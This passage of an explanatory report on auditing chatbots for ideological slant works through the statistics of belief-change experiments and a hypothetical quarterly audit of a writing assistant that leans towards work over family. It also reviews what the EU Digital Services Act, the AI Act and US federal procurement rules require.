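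Releasing by community takes far more people. Suppose a study surveys 1,000 people in each of 100 communities, and opinions within a community have a correlation of 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11, so the 100,000 responses give about as much precision as 9,100 independent ones. With half of the communities in each group, the study would usually detect a shift of 0.06 SD, but not one of 0.034 SD unless earlier answers explained much of the variation. Adding communities would help much more than surveying more people in each.

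Researchers who can't persuade a company to take part could pay regular users to stop using chatbots for a few months, much as Broockman and Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN. This would measure the whole effect of using a chatbot, including the time it saves and whatever people read instead. To link a change in opinion to a slant, the researchers would have to use an audit to predict, before the experiment began, which way opinions would move on each topic.

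Some people paid to stop using their chatbot would keep using it. If only 60% stopped, the measured effect would be 60% of its true size, and the study would need 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many people. Those who did stop would still read other people's AI-edited posts, so we could learn little from a null result about slants that had already spread.

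## What would a complete audit involve, and who could run it?

A complete audit would measure a model's slant, check it for drift and test whether users' beliefs have changed, all on the same question. Suppose a company runs one every quarter on its writing assistant, asking whether the assistant favours paid work over family life more than human writers do.

### An invented quarterly audit

The company publishes the question before it collects any outputs, so that nobody can later search for whichever value moved. In a typical case, a user writes "I can't come in on Saturday because it's my daughter's birthday" and asks for a more professional version. The assistant returns "I'm so sorry, but I have a family commitment on Saturday. I'd be glad to make up the time on Sunday." The email is good, but the user never offered to work on Sunday, and an assistant that adds such offers to thousands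 of emails favours work.

To get realistic prompts, the company randomly samples 1,500 requests that touch on both work and family from users who have agreed to have their requests used. Staff change the names and other identifying details. The sample stays the same from quarter to quarter, and the team that trains the assistant never sees it. Once a year the company draws a new sample and runs the current version of the assistant on both samples to connect the old results with the new ones.

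For the human baseline, paid writers answer the same 1,500 requests without AI. Writers' own lives can affect their answers, and parents of small children might write a different email about the birthday than people without children. So the company recruits writers of various ages, occupations and family situations, and publishes the makeup of the group.

Two coders score texts from −2 (clearly puts family first) to +2 (clearly puts work first), without knowing who or what wrote them. They follow a written guide for hard cases, such as whether an apology counts as favouring work. Their coefficient of agreement must be at least 0.75, in the middle of the range Gerbner's team achieved for violence. If they fall short, they revise the guide and try again on new texts.

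Each version of the assistant answers each request four times, which gives 6,000 texts, and an AI judge scores them all. The coders also label random samples of 1,000 texts each from the current version, a fixed reference version and the human writers. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with the coders', the margin of error for the slant is about 0.07 SD. Most of that comes from the limited number of hand labels, so collecting more outputs would barely reduce it.

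The reference version is the least slanted one so far, at 0.02 SD from the human texts. The hand labels for its output and for the human texts are reused each quarter. The coders also relabel 100 old texts each quarter, mixed in with the new ones, to check whether their standards have changed.

The company also decides in advance how large a shift would matter. It chooses 0.10 SD for the outputs and 0.05 SD for beliefs. These limits are judgements about what is at stake, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

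To test beliefs, the company recruits 7,000 people who often use the assistant for this kind of writing. For three months, a random half use the current version and the rest use the reference version. Before and after, everyone answers the same ten questions, such as whether a parent who turns down a promotion to spend more time at home has made a good choice. The company links each person's answers to a count of the relevant texts they wrote with the assistant, but not to the texts. If the counts are low, a null result may only mean that people had little exposure. If earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with later ones, the company would usually detect a difference of 0.05 SD between the two groups.

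This quarter, the assistant leans 0.15 SD towards work, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.22. Users of the current version moved 0.02 SD further towards work than users of the reference version, with a 90% interval from −0.008 to +0.048. The company can therefore report that the assistant has a slant and that any effect on beliefs was probably below the company's limit.

The table gives the strongest claim each outcome would justify. "No" means the whole 90% interval lies within the limit. If an interval extends beyond the limit and includes zero, the result is inconclusive.

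| Slant? | Belief change? | Strongest justified sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "The assistant favours work more than human writers do, and three months of using it moved users' beliefs the same way." |
| Yes | No | "The assistant favours work more than human writers do, but any effect of three months' use on beliefs was smaller than 0.05 SD." |
| No | Yes | "Using the current version changed users' beliefs, but the audit found no slant on this question that would explain it." |
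| No | No | "Any slant on this question was smaller than 0.10 SD, and any effect of three months' use on beliefs was smaller than 0.05 SD." |

Even the first sentence does not mean that the slant caused the change in beliefs. The two versions may differ in other ways that affect users, unless the company creates them by giving one model two sets of instructions.

### What companies, researchers and regulators can see

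| | What they can use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Real conversations, every version, random assignment | They choose the question and whether to publish |
| Outside researchers | Programming interfaces, donated conversations, simulated accounts | They have no random sample of real use and no access to unreleased versions |
| Regulators | Legal powers to demand data | The law limits which services and risks they can investigate |

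Only a company could run every step of the hypothetical audit alone. If it did, outsiders would have to trust that it had described the experiment fully. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a study by a platform company and outside researchers during which the company temporarily changed its algorithm without disclosing it. If a company made an undisclosed change to its model halfway through the panel, outsiders would not know which versions the results compared. A dated log of every change would help them identify the versions.

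A company can analyse private conversations without having its staff read them. A model can read each conversation inside the company's systems and record only a few labels, such as the topic and a score for how much the conversation favours work over family. Software then adds up the labels and releases a total only if it covers enough people. Huang and colleagues took a similar approach in their study of Claude's values.

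A minimum group size does not always protect people. If one total covers 1,000 users and another covers the same users plus one more, subtracting one total from the other reveals the extra person's label. The company can prevent this by adding a little random noise to each total. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 users' texts favour work, and the noise added to that count has a standard deviation of 14. This blurs the percentage by only 0.14 points, compared with an ordinary sampling error of 0.5 points. Protecting individuals this way barely reduces the accuracy of a slant audit, because the audit needs only the total.

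Checking the judge is harder because coders can't label conversations that no one is allowed to read. They need conversations from users who consent, and users who agree to share what they write about their families may write differently from other users.

Outside researchers most often use a programming interface (API), which is cheap but can leave out the consumer product's instructions, search tools and memory. Tsirtsis and colleagues could imitate X's "Explain this post" feature through an API only because X had published its instructions to Grok. An auditor who sent Grok the same posts without those instructions could easily have missed the slant, because it depended largely on one of the instructions.

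Products can also disappear. LinkedIn offered its AI post-improvement feature for more than two years, then withdrew it shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted their paper. Outsiders can no longer measure how the feature edited people's posts unless someone kept the outputs.

Donated conversations show what particular people actually read, but donors choose what to share. In the Princeton election audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project let participants read every answer and hide any part of it before the researchers saw it. This protection is sensible, but the most personalised answers are also likely to contain the most personal details, so participants may hide the passages that would be most useful for an audit of personalisation.

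Simulated accounts avoid this problem. A researcher could give one new account the history of a new mother and another the history of a new father, then ask both for help with an email about working late. The researcher controls exactly how the accounts differ and needs no real person's data. But twenty invented messages are a poor imitation of two years of use, and a simulated user has no beliefs to measure.

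Researchers can still test beliefs by recruiting people and building their own assistant on top of an API, as Jakesch and colleagues did. But they usually can't assign people to different versions of the product that everybody else uses.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties. As of December 2026 they do not yet apply to ChatGPT, but they already apply to X and LinkedIn.

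It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Ordinary chat doesn't necessarily search the web. They think there is a case for treating chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If regulators or courts disagree, ordinary chat, such as help with an email about a daughter's birthday, could fall outside the strictest rules.

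Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act matter most for slant. Article 34 requires companies to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights, such as freedom of information and non-discrimination. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the company's expense and gives the auditors access to all relevant data. Article 40 gives regulators and approved researchers access to data.

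Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that these duties largely fail to cover the kind of slant they measured. An edit that makes a post more favourable to gun control is not illegal, and it need not be false or misleading, so it doesn't count as disinformation. They think such edits could harm civic discourse, but doubt that judges would call this a systemic risk without evidence that the edits change opinions or votes. The yearly audit may not help either, because the auditors check whether a company has met its legal duties. If slant isn't a systemic risk, a company that has never measured it could pass.

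This reading may be a little too pessimistic about elections, since Article 34 covers "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones. It is more convincing for a slant on work and family life, which has no obvious link to voting. The company's position would be weaker if its assistant pushed mothers' texts towards family and fathers' towards work, because that would raise a question of discrimination.

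The need for causal evidence also creates a circular problem. The best evidence would come from an experiment like the invented panel, which a company is best placed to run. But the company may have no legal duty to run it until someone has shown that the slant is a systemic risk.

### What researchers can request

Article 40 offers researchers two routes to data. They can get data already public on a service's interface, which is of limited use for ChatGPT because most conversations are private. For private data, they have to become "vetted researchers". According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. This route opened on 29 October 2025. The national regulator, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's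 Coimisiún na Meán, normally has 80 working days to decide on an application.

The available data would suit a slant audit well. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples such as records of what individual users saw, results of experiments on new features, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. Researchers may have to analyse sensitive data inside a secure system without taking copies away. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request, but commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing it.

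However, researchers can request only data that exists. If OpenAI had compared two versions of ChatGPT on random groups of users, researchers could ask for the results. Article 40 does not let them require OpenAI to run such a comparison or to ask users about their beliefs.

Companies have also been slow to share data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency lists formal proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok that include suspected failures to give researchers public data. AliExpress has since made binding commitments, and the Commission has reached preliminary findings against the other three. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, is using the private-data route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

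### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and systems more directly. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties phased in since then, though Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as not yet in force. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the largest models, gained new enforcement powers on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

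The date doesn't affect their main argument, which is that the duties in the Act don't fit this kind of slant:

- Developers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they have to test for a lean in edited text.
- Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues think a lean in users' texts is unlikely to qualify.
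- Systems intended to influence elections count as high-risk. A writing assistant has no such purpose, even if it has such an effect. The amending law has also postponed these duties until December 2027.
- Publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The disclosure rule would do little about slant even without the exception, because a label would show readers that AI had edited a post but not which way the edit had shifted its slant.

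### US rules for models the government buys

US federal rules explicitly address ideological slant, but only in models that federal agencies buy. The rules follow from a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget's memo to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires models to be truthful about facts and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

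In most of the audits described earlier, nobody has shown that the developer wanted the slant. A slant that came from training data would conflict with the general demand for neutrality, but it is less clear that it would break the specific rule for developers, which includes the word "intentionally."

Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a summary of the model's training and test results. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. The memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example, but sets no baseline and no limit on how far a model may lean. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

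Agencies must also let their staff report outputs that violate the principles. These reports will catch an openly partisan answer but, like a per-output classifier, will miss a slant spread across many individually reasonable answers.

The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office's director extends it, and agencies are still turning it into contract terms. The Department of Energy (2026) added the principles to its purchasing guidance in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, and the June draft required them to comply. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments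 show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft. GSA then made some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, and the final clause took effect on 19 October.

### Who would set the baseline?

Neither the EU nor the US requires companies to remove a measured slant from the chatbots they offer to the public. The main objection to such a duty is that governments would choose the baseline. A government that wanted a higher birth rate could define neutral writing as encouraging people to have children. A company would then have to make its chatbot favour family life, and its audit would record this as zero slant. The title of the US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" suggests that the risk is real, since it names only one side's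 ideology as the problem.

EU officials answer the related complaint that the DSA threatens free speech by saying that it does not rule on individual posts. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* describes an official report that stresses this repeatedly. This is a fair reply to a charge of censorship but a weak one to concerns about slant, because a government could change the average lean of a billion answers without ruling on any of them.

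Companies already choose a baseline whenever they train a model, and users have no vote on it. This justifies some outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show that governments would choose better. People can also switch chatbots more easily than governments, although many models have similar leanings, which makes switching less useful.

Governments could avoid much of the problem by requiring companies to measure and publish slant without requiring them to correct it. A company would report how its assistant's output compares with several baselines, such as human writing, the user's own draft and output from earlier versions of the assistant. Readers who disagree about what is neutral could each use the baseline they prefer. For example, a government could require a company to report how its assistant changes the balance between work and family in users' drafts without defining the right balance.

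Publication can still put pressure on companies, particularly if the government is also a large customer. A government that chooses the questions could require audits of what chatbots write about its opponents' policies but not about its own. This would be harder if outside researchers could add their own questions and get the data they needed to answer them.
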